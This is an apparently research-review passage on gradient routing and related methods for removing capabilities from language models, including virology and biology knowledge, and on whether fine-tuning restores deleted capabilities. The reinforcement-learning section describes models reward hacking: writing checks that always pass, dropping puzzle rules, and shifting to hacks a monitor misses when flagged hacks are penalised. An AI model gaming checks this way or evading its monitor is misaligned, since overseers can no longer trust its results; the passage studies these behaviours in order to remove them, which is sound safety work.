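The backward pass starts from the loss L. One can draw the calculation as a graph in which each node is an intermediate result, such as a neuron's output, and an edge runs from each result to every later result that uses it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a node v adds up v's effects through all the nodes u that use it directly. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by an edge weight α, which the developer can set separately for every training example:

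G(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) × G(u) × ∂u/∂v, with G(L) = 1.

If every α is 1, G(v) is the ordinary derivative.

Suppose an input of 2 goes to two neurons with weights 1 and 2, and their outputs of 2 and 4 add up to 6. The right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is −8 for each weight. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises both weights by 0.8. If α is 0 on the edge leaving the first neuron, its weight stays at 1 while the other still rises to 2.8. If α is −0.75, the first weight falls to 0.4, so training makes that neuron worse at this example. The network's output on this step is 6 in every case, because α does not affect the forward pass.

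In PyTorch, a common programming library, the method takes one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` keeps its value but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so the mask scales the gradient without changing the output. Dropout would use `mask * act` alone, which changes both.

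### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a removal method called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it on a model with 28 million weights and 400,000 children's stories, with those that mention trees or forests as the forget set. The procedure was as follows:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons with random starting weights to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
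2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forget set, reduce or reverse the gradient that reaches the original neurons of those five layers.
3. Ablate: delete the added neurons.
4. Repair the damage by fine-tuning on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

In the original neurons, each word's gradient is multiplied by a weight, α, that depends on how much more common the word is in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree" occurs only in forget stories, so its α is −0.75. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, and its α is about 0.27. "Mom" is more common in retain stories and has an α of about 0.99, so it trains the original neurons almost normally.

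Cloud and colleagues imitated imperfect labelling by labelling only some of the forget stories and treating the others as retain stories. They compared ERA with RMU, DEMix, and filtering out the labelled forget stories. DEMix replaces each feed-forward network with two complete ones, called experts. Labelled forget stories pass only through the forget expert, and all other stories pass only through the retain expert. After training, the developer deletes the forget expert.

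With complete labels, RMU raised the forget loss most. At every lower level of labelling, ERA raised it more than any alternative, including filtering. DEMix failed at all of these lower levels because deleting its forget expert lowered the forget loss. The forget expert had trained only on labelled forget stories, while the retain expert had trained on a much larger collection that included the unlabelled ones, so the retain expert was better at predicting stories about trees.

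ERA's advantage came with a higher loss on retain stories, and this loss grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more data. The effect on forget stories came from routing. The deletion made almost no difference in a control model that they expanded, cut back and repaired in the same way but trained without routing.

A high forget loss can still have different causes. A model trained without any forest stories continued a sentence about a big oak tree with "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob", apparently because it had not learned what an oak tree is. Given the same prompt, an ERA model wrote "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch". It evidently still associated trees with squirrels and branches but had lost some of its grammar. Cloud and colleagues published only two samples per model for this prompt, so they only hint that part of the increase in loss came from broken sentences.

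Preliminary measurements suggested that the negative gradients had not merely taught the original neurons to avoid words such as "tree", which had been another of the researchers' concerns. Compared with a model never trained on forget stories, the ERA model had a lower loss on the routed words and a higher loss on the other words in those stories.

### The virology model

Cloud and colleagues then tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and about half of a standard collection of texts on hazardous biology. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight of its 20 layers.

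Deletion alone wasn't selective, since it raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). Perplexity on web text rose from about 19 to about 130. The loss on hazardous biology still rose by 1.64 when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the damage went beyond those tokens.

A likely reason for the general damage is that the 80 neurons were active on all text, and ordinary text could update them too. The rest of the network could therefore come to depend on them for ordinary English, and it was never trained with them removed. LayerDrop does train a network with some of its layers removed.

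The repair used about 4 million tokens of web text and was followed by a brief retraining on hazardous texts. Cloud and colleagues don't report losses measured between the two steps, so it is unclear from their results how selective the deletion was after the repair alone.

### Absorption

ERA works with incomplete labels even though the unlabelled forest stories can update every neuron in the model. Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation. Routing the labelled stories creates features in the designated neurons that are useful for forest stories in general. These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about forests.

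A model with two neurons shows the effect. Its prediction is the sum of their outputs, r and f, and the right answer on forget examples is 1. A labelled example updates only f, the removable neuron, while an unlabelled one updates both equally. If training takes small steps and half the examples have labels, f ends at 2/3 and r at 1/3, so deleting f leaves a prediction of 1/3. If all the labelled examples come first, f reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones appear, which leaves no error for r to learn from.

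With filtering or DEMix, f is missing on unlabelled examples, so r has to reach 1 alone. This is why it matters that all the neurons take part in the forward pass. In a real network, the separation could also reinforce itself, since a neuron that already responds to forests and strongly affects the output tends to receive larger updates from the next forest story.

Cloud and colleagues saw a similar spread from a narrow label to a broader subject when they routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal signal. The output words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado and Texas. Subtracting 30 from the number made the model write mostly about California and other states. But the word list is weak evidence for absorption, because words with related meanings tend to have similar output weights in any language model.

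Shilov and colleagues offer more direct evidence for absorption from a related method, where unlabelled forget text mainly updated the designated weights. But later work on other tasks did not clearly reproduce this pattern, so absorption remains a hypothesis.

### Removable modules for several subjects

A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of virology for one group of users and its knowledge of cybersecurity for another. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a single model trained to allow this. The training method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer, next to a large shared core.

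On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with a probability the developer sets (0.5 in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the core works alone except in a fifth of batches, where one randomly chosen module is added so that the core learns to work with or without modules. After training, the developer keeps the modules a user is allowed to have and deletes the others. Because the core has mostly trained without any given module, GRAM needs no repair after deletion.

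The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues express each result as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ideal is at least 1 on retained subjects and 0 on removed ones. Even a model that has never trained on virology scores well above 0, because it learns English and general science from other text.

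With complete labels, GRAM roughly matched separate models trained on filtered data, and it used a fifth of the training compute to cover five combinations of subjects. A simpler method did about as well. It trains a model without the sensitive subjects, freezes it, and then fine-tunes a small adapter for each one. A developer with complete labels therefore doesn't need gradient routing to get a removable part.

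The advantage of routing appeared when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the fine-tuned adapters. In GRAM, unlabelled text passed through and updated all the modules, whereas the other two methods treated it as ordinary text. Absorption would produce this result, but Roland and colleagues say they haven't tested the mechanism directly. GRAM's modules also worked together better than the adapters did. Switching on all four modules left virology performance unchanged, while switching on all four adapters made it worse.

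These experiments omit DEMix because it does badly when one subject has far less text than the rest. It has no shared core, so each expert has to learn basic English from its own share of the data.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. But they trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights, and GRAM's result on the retained subject at 5 billion did not fit the trend. They attribute this to unsuitable settings. All these results are losses on text, not scores on tasks, and none of the models had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

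### Removing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used a tiny network that moved around a grid of 25 squares. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

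If a developer uses a monitor to flag hacks and reduce their reward, the model may learn the kinds of hack that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues instead use the monitor to decide which weights to update. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two small groups of neurons to every feed-forward layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

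| Type of answer | Active adapters | Updated adapters |
|---|---|---|
| main task, not flagged | both | both |
| main task, flagged as a hack | both | forget adapter, with its gradient doubled |
| separate task without hacks | retain | retain |

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. An ordinary answer updates two adapters, so without the doubling, blocking one would roughly halve the learning from a flagged answer. The model would then learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and training would again favour hacks that the monitor misses.

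The adapters also have to be separate neurons. If each one added a correction to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be identical on every unflagged answer, and the adapters would tend to learn the same things.

#### A number puzzle with editable tests

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number and return its solution along with the program that checks it. It could cheat by writing a check that always passes, removing the rule that each number be used once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every check that always passes but none of the other hacks.

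Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 60.2% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, and it hacked on 4.7% of answers where cheating was possible. Penalising flagged hacks stopped the model from using checks that always pass, but it then removed the rule about the numbers on about 26% of answers, which a developer relying on the monitor would have missed.

With GRAFT, the complete model hacked on up to 38% of answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the model hacked on 1.6% of answers and solved 79.2% of the puzzles without cheating. The paper's text gives the improvement as roughly 16 points, although these figures give 19. A model with the same two adapters but no routing still hacked on about 22% of answers after the deletion, so the low rate depended on the routing.

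However, this experiment doesn't test absorption. The complete model learned the easy, detectable hack and kept using it, so training gave it little incentive to explore the others. Undetected hacks never became common in training, so the retain adapter had few to learn from. GRAFT also had less of an advantage when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. In that setting, inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards, did equally well.

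#### Six small tasks

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million weights on six simple tasks. In some of these tasks, undetected hacks did occur throughout training. In one of them, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned an unintended bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed". A model trained with a penalty for flagged answers learned to say "indeed" consistently.

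After deletion, GRAFT hacked less than the alternatives and still did better at the tasks than the original model. In these experiments, Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged hacks when training the retain adapter alone, so routing alone doesn't explain the results. They then reduced the share of detectable hacks that the monitor caught from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every level, GRAFT hacked less than a model trained with penalties, but it often did worse at the task.

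The method can fail if the monitor misses the more common kind of hack. In an addition task with the same bonus words, the monitor flagged "indeed", and about four-fifths of the model's hacks before training were detectable. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after deletion. GRAFT also can't teach an honest answer that the model never tries. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt and never learned to sort.

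#### Imitating recorded examples

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned by imitating recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and Ward and colleagues labelled a random 20% of those. They tested the model on 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while the original model and one trained only on honest attempts each hacked on about 30% of the tasks. A model trained with the same adapters but without routing hacked on about 80%.

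A perfect deletion should leave a model that behaves like one never trained on the hacks, so a hacking rate of zero suggests that the retain adapter learned to suppress hacking. It may have had to counteract the forget adapter on honest examples. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with nearly all the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method.

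Because the set of examples was fixed, the result can't be explained by the model ceasing to explore other hacks. Absorption could explain it, but so could a simpler effect. If the forget adapter already makes an unlabelled hack likely, that example produces only a small update anywhere. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on the small tasks, they did not find the clear separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues reported.

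These experiments also differ from the virology model in what they remove. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a behaviour requires, from a disposition, which determines whether the model engages in that behaviour. Qwen3-8B could already cheat before it had either adapter, and deleting the forget adapter leaves its original weights unchanged. GRAFT removed a disposition to cheat that the model had acquired in training, but nothing in the results suggests that it removed the capability.

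### Labels and a part chosen in advance

Unlike LayerDrop and targeted dropout, gradient routing needs labels for the capability, though they can be as crude as a list of 20 tokens. The failure on the addition task suggests that the choice of labeled examples matters as well as their number.

With gradient routing, the developer also has to decide before training where the removable part will be, how large to make it and how strongly to block updates elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to these choices, which makes it hard to balance the removal effect against performance on retain data. If the developer later wants to remove a subject that has no part of its own, deleting the existing parts won't help. LayerDrop, by contrast, leaves the choice of what to remove until after training, and targeted dropout chooses weights by their ranking.

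Even with good labels and a well-chosen part, gradient routing can't remove what the network also learns from the retain data. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, then tested how well a new decoder could redraw each group from the second half alone. The average error was 0.32 for the digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 for 5 to 9, so the separation worked. But it depended on a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without the penalty, a network trained only on the digits 5 to 9 encoded images in a way that let a decoder redraw both groups equally well, with an error of 0.08 for each.

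## Is it better to mask the forward pass or the gradient?

The two masks work best on different data. A gradient mask on the forget data keeps the rest of the network from learning the capability, and a forward mask on the retain data trains the rest to work without the removable part. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues combined the two masks in a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

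### A network with two parts

A small derivation, rather than an experiment, shows why forget and retain data need different masks. As in the two-neuron model of absorption, the network's output on forget data is w_F + w_R, where w_F comes from the removable part and w_R from the rest. The correct output is 1, and training reduces the squared error.

With a gradient mask on labelled forget data, the removable weight w_F can reach 1, which leaves the retained weight w_R nothing to learn from later unlabelled examples. Switching w_F off on those examples makes w_R learn the answer instead, so the capability remains after w_F is deleted.

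Randomly dropping the removable part on forget data also trains the rest of the network to replace it, but more slowly. Suppose w_F has reached 1, there is no gradient mask, and the removable part is then turned off on every second forget example. If each step changes every active weight by a quarter of the remaining error, w_R is 0.73 and w_F is 0.35 after 20 steps. Eventually, w_R converges to 1 and w_F to 0.

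A developer could also switch off the rest of the network on labelled forget examples, so that the removable part has to produce the answer alone. If both weights start at 0, the result is the same as with a gradient mask. But the rest of a real network already knows useful things, such as grammar. If w_R starts at 0.4 for this reason, the masks lead to different results:

| Treatment of labelled forget data | w_R | w_F | Complete output | Output after deletion |
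|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient mask on the rest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| forward mask on the rest | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| random dropout of the removable part | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the forward mask, the removable part has to relearn what the rest of the network has already learned, so the complete network overshoots the target. Training on an unlabelled forget example with both parts on would then lower both weights, including w_R, which holds general knowledge.

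The developer wants the rest of the network to handle retain data entirely on its own. Switching off the removable part on some retain examples achieves this, just as dropping only one of two units moved the whole function into the other. In principle, switching it off on even a small share of the retain data is enough.

### How SGTM combines the masks

SGTM treats each training text in one of three ways:

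| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| labelled forget | whole network on | removable part only |
| labelled retain | removable part off | the rest only |
| unlabelled | whole network on | all |

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The removable part of each of the 16 layers was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier classed as biology, 3.7% of the text, were the labelled forget data. A random tenth of the other articles were labelled retain data, and the rest were treated as unlabelled. An article on medicine or chemistry that contained some biology would therefore usually pass through the whole network without a mask.

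The forward mask on retain data trains the network to work without one chosen part, much as LayerDrop trains a network to tolerate many possible deletions. LayerDrop almost never trains the network in the exact form that a developer will later use, whereas SGTM runs about a tenth of the retain text through the network exactly as it will be after the deletion. Cloud and colleagues did not train their virology model this way, which is probably one reason its predictions on ordinary web text became much worse after deletion.

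The best evidence on what each mask contributes comes from GRAM, the modular method from the previous section. Roland and colleagues varied its two masks separately, using models with about 26 million weights and fully labelled children's stories. They measured results as compute ratios, where a ratio of 1 matches an ordinary model.

They first varied how often ordinary stories ran with one of the removable modules switched on. When this happened on 40% to 80% of batches, the core's ratio was about 0.93 both with and without a module. When a module was on in every batch, the core alone fell to 0.79, because it had come to depend on one. When modules were never on, the core alone reached 0.98, but switching on a module lowered this to 0.87.

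They then varied how often stories on the removable subjects could update the core. The ratio on removed subjects was 0.69 with a complete gradient mask and 0.89 with none. But the complete mask also lowered the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.97 to 0.90, and on subjects whose module stayed in place from 1.04 to 0.88. In GRAM, the forward mask mainly controlled how much removal harmed the abilities that were meant to stay, while the gradient mask mainly controlled how much it weakened the model on the removed subjects.

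### Masking neurons or masking weights

A gradient mask can act on a neuron's output, as in the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, or directly on the weights, as in SGTM. The difference shows up in a single neuron outside the removable part. Let its input be 2, its incoming weight 1 and its outgoing weight 1, so that it adds 2 to the network's output. If the right output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are as follows:

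| Gradient for | No mask | Mask on the neuron's output | Mask on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| incoming weight | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| outgoing weight | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| input from earlier layers | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Masking the neuron's output has two drawbacks. The outgoing weight still learns from the forget data, so some of the capability can leak into a part that the developer will keep. The mask also stops the gradient from passing back through this neuron to earlier layers, so the removable neurons there receive an incomplete gradient even though they are supposed to learn from this example.

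SGTM computes all gradients normally, then sets those of the retained weights to zero just before the update. It does this in every layer. Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers, so forget data could still update the others.

Setting a weight's gradient to zero doesn't completely stop the weight from changing, because common optimisers, the routines that turn gradients into updates, also use a running average of earlier gradients. This is probably why Roland and colleagues, following SGTM, give each part of the network its own optimiser and run only the optimisers of the parts that should learn.

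### Which variant worked best

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM on the Wikipedia task with four other ways of masking and two ways of filtering. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They compared how high each method's loss on biology was at the same loss on other subjects.

| Method | Treatment of labelled biology text | Trade-off |
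|---|---|---|
| SGTM | no weight outside the removable part learns | better than both filters |
| SGTM with shared output weights | weights leading out of heads and neurons also learn | worse than both filters |
| SGTM with shared attention | all attention weights and the second feed-forward matrix also learn | worse than both filters |
| earlier gradient routing | blocks gradients at neuron outputs in some layers | similar to the weak filter |
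| activation masking | switches off everything outside the removable part | similar to the weak filter |

Of these methods, activation masking is the most similar to dropout. The paper describes it as a "deterministic data-dependent dropout layer", and it corresponds to the forward mask on the rest of the network in the two-part calculation. It used compute less efficiently than the weak filter, probably because one sixty-fourth of the feed-forward neurons and one attention head per layer had to predict biology text without using what the rest of the network had learned.

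The earlier form of gradient routing was less efficient still. At the end of training, its losses on both biology and other text were roughly those of the weak-filter model after only 20% of its training. The two SGTM variants with shared weights finished with a lower loss on other subjects than full SGTM but removed less biology for that loss. (Shilov and colleagues liken the version with shared attention to Memorization Sinks, although that method uses forward masks.)

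The comparison gave every masking method the same number of removable heads and neurons. This was fair, but that number may have suited some methods better than others. The comparison also didn't include a version of SGTM without the forward mask on retain data, so we can't tell from it how much that mask contributed.

SGTM removed more biology than a filter that deletes every biology article, because articles on other subjects also contain biology. A filtered model learns that biology with all its weights, whereas SGTM can collect some of it in the removable part. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics as the forget set.

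### How much unlabelled text leaks through

On Wikipedia, nobody knows exactly how much biology is unlabeled. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured leakage on their bilingual children's stories, where they could hide a known share of the labels. The model was meant to retain English and forget Spanish.

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label and could update the whole network. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The paper defines leakage as the ratio of these token counts, 965,000 to 144 million, or about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on every Spanish story that the filter misses.

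For the largest of these models, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish labels were missing. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that the method may improve with scale. However, the larger models also trained on more text, and the removable part stayed the same size, so it made up a smaller share of the network. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and an eightfold range of small models is a weak basis for predicting how the method will work in models a thousand times larger.

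The true leakage may also be higher than these figures, because Shilov and colleagues calculated them without the correction to the output probabilities they used elsewhere. English and Spanish are also easier to tell apart than biology and medicine, which share much of their vocabulary.

A second set of bilingual runs varied the quality of the classifier. Filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the classifier caught every Spanish story, and SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of them. In most cases, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish labels missing, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

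#### Gradients on unlabelled text

If absorption explains the low leakage, unlabelled Spanish stories should mostly change the removable part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues computed a trained bilingual model's gradients on new stories, without applying any masks. They divided the size of each part's gradient by the size of its weights, because the removable part is much smaller than the rest.

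Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable part of the network than in the rest, and English stories did the opposite. The removable part also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. In the rest, gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish.

This last result is the least favourable for absorption. Low leakage requires the rest of the network to learn little from unlabelled Spanish, yet Spanish stories still produced sizeable gradients in that part of the network. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size, since large gradients pointing in conflicting directions could cancel out. The model had also trained with complete labels, so the test doesn't show how the separation develops when many labels are missing.

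### What SGTM costs

Shilov and colleagues express the cost on Wikipedia as a compute penalty. They trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million weights and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α × (training compute)^(−β)

to each kind of text. From the curve they read off how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute. The table gives the penalties after removal, in percent. High is good for biology and bad for the other rows.

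| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| general knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 6%.) The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones saw more general text in place of the removed text.

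A 5% penalty on general knowledge is small for a research model, though it would be expensive in a very large training run. The loss in related subjects is much greater. SGTM did considerably better on those subjects than the strict filter but much worse than the weak one, and the weak filter removed biology knowledge only slightly less thoroughly. A developer who cares about medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter unless the biology knowledge it leaves in the model is dangerous.

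The complete model is also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Training on labelled biology articles could update only the small removable part, which evidently lacked the capacity to learn the subject well. This weakness matters if the developer wants to offer the complete model to medical researchers and publish the reduced one.

In one version, Shilov and colleagues loosened the masking by enlarging the removable part to 256 neurons per layer and letting all data update the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) and the second feed-forward matrix. This lowered the biology penalty before removal to 30%, and the penalty after removal was still 88%. On related subjects the penalty was 3%, and general knowledge improved by 1%. A developer who wants both the full model and the one with the part removed therefore has to accept somewhat less thorough removal.

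All these results measure loss on text. Shilov and colleagues checked that the higher loss on biology was spread over many words rather than caused by a few extreme ones, which makes it more likely that the model had lost real knowledge. But their models were too small to get meaningful scores on a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably far more than dangerous material would. Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt.

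### Later tests of the combination

No one seems to have independently replicated SGTM's removal result so far. In the closest study, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, again with biology as the forget set. They used ordinary training first, then SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps, depending on the model. But they never deleted the removable part. They wanted to know whether SGTM separates biology from other subjects throughout the model, and whether this makes biology easier to remove by other methods.

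More SGTM training made the model's internal signals for biology more distinct from those for other text, with the biggest change between 40% and 60% of the steps. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three fine-tuning methods that make a model forget. With two of the methods, for the same rise in biology loss, the loss on other text rose only about a quarter as much in the well-separated models as in the ordinary one. With the third, the difference was only a factor of 1.3, within the margin of error.

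This is useful evidence that the masks change how the whole model represents a subject, but it doesn't establish that deleting the designated part works. The study also isn't fully independent, since Wybitul worked on the original gradient routing paper too. The study's listed learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a tenth of what Shilov and colleagues used.

Jin and colleagues applied the same pair of masks to much larger, already pretrained models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts to hold hazardous knowledge. Training on hazardous text can use all the experts but updates only the new ones, while training on general text switches the new ones off. The router learns from both kinds of text.

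Masks affect only what a network learns during later training, but a pretrained model already has hazardous knowledge in its original experts. REX therefore starts the new experts as copies of those that the router chooses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. It also scales down the originals so that they compete less for hazardous text. Jin and colleagues expect the knowledge left in the original experts to fade as those experts train only on general text. Two extra loss terms encourage the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.

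In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. This addresses two objections to SGTM's evidence, because the model is more than a hundred times larger and the measure is a test of knowledge instead of a loss. But the finished public model doesn't rely on the masks alone. REX freezes the attention layers and embeddings while it moves the knowledge, so any hazardous knowledge stored there stays after the experts are deleted, and Jin and colleagues then apply a light round of RMU to remove what remains.

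## Do deleted capabilities return under fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can usually bring a deleted capability back. The amount of data this takes varies by model, from a few examples to nearly as much text as it would take to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. The speed of recovery therefore provides information about the deletion that the forget loss measured immediately afterwards doesn't.

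### Why fast recovery is a bad sign

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a deleted capability is most informative when researchers also measure how much a model trained only on the retain set needs to learn it. Researchers fine-tune both models on the same new text, so if the model with the deletion learns the capability much sooner, its remaining weights probably still held the capability or most of what supports it.

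Two models can fail equally but recover at different speeds. Suppose a capability needs two weights in sequence. Weight a detects a subject, and weight b uses that detection to predict a word. The output is a × b, and the correct output is 1. Deletion removes b but leaves a at 1, and fine-tuning trains a replacement for b, starting from 0. In a model that never learned the subject, both weights start at 0.1. Each fine-tuning step changes each weight by a quarter of the remaining error, multiplied by the other weight.

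| Fine-tuning steps | Output after deletion | Output of the model that never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Both models perform almost equally badly at first. The first passes 0.9 after 6 fine-tuning steps and the second after 14, because the deletion left the detector intact in the first model.

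The evidence is stronger when fine-tuning on some facts brings back others that the fine-tuning text doesn't contain, since the model can't have learned those from the new text. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports this recovery in models fine-tuned to forget. It attributes the problem to neurons that learned to suppress the forgotten facts while the facts stayed in the model. Further fine-tuning can then remove the suppression. Deletion only removes weights, so it adds no suppressing neurons. Fast recovery after a deletion therefore more likely means that part of the original mechanism remains.

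Fine-tuning does not always restore deleted capabilities. In one test in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts recovered little beyond those facts. In another test in the same paper, fine-tuning on harmless data restored forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* counts this as a failure of unlearning, since the same data should not teach the material to a model that never saw it.

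### How the test can mislead

A badly damaged model may relearn slowly because it has trouble learning anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning procedure to 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B made with various unlearning methods. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the version made with a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so they would look robust if judged by relearning scores alone.

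Accuracy before relearning also affects the comparison. If one model goes from 30% to 50% on the forgotten questions and another from 45% to 55%, the first gains more but the second ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves each model at many stages of unlearning, runs the same relearning procedure on every saved version, and compares versions that had nearly the same accuracy on those questions beforehand.

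Poorly chosen fine-tuning settings can make any model look safe. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning procedure to several unlearned models and a model trained only on retain data. None of the models recovered anything with one optimiser, and all of them lost their general abilities with another, so neither result is informative about robustness. The procedure was much more effective with access to the forgotten examples than with indirect substitutes. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which scores a model by how long relearning takes, reports that the size of the updates also affects how well a test distinguishes between methods.

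Even a well-run comparison may not carry over from one dataset to another. *UNO* (2025) took image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture and retrained each on 20 examples for 50 updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than a generator retrained from scratch without them, but on celebrity photographs every unlearned model produced more. These results come from a single run, but they are a reason not to judge a method by one forget set.

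### Pruning after ordinary training

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied the effects of finding and deleting a concept's neurons in a trained model. They fine-tuned small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

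The table gives F1 scores across all kinds of names, averaged over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 are compact versions of BERT and GPT-2.

| Model and deleted neurons | Before | After deletion | 2 passes of retraining | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
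| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered nearly all of its score in two passes through the data with half its neurons removed. This is often cited as evidence that pruned concepts come back quickly, and it does show that the rest of the network could take over the task.

The pruned models' relearning is weaker evidence that the concept had survived the deletion. The retraining data contained about 15,000 sentences with more than 7,000 labelled place names, so it taught the deleted concept directly. The original DistilBERT had needed only three passes through its training data to learn the task. Lo and colleagues didn't include a model that had never learned to mark place names, so their results don't show whether the pruned model relearned faster than a model learning the task for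 the first time. The deletion also wasn't selective, because it wrecked the model's ability to recognise names of every kind.

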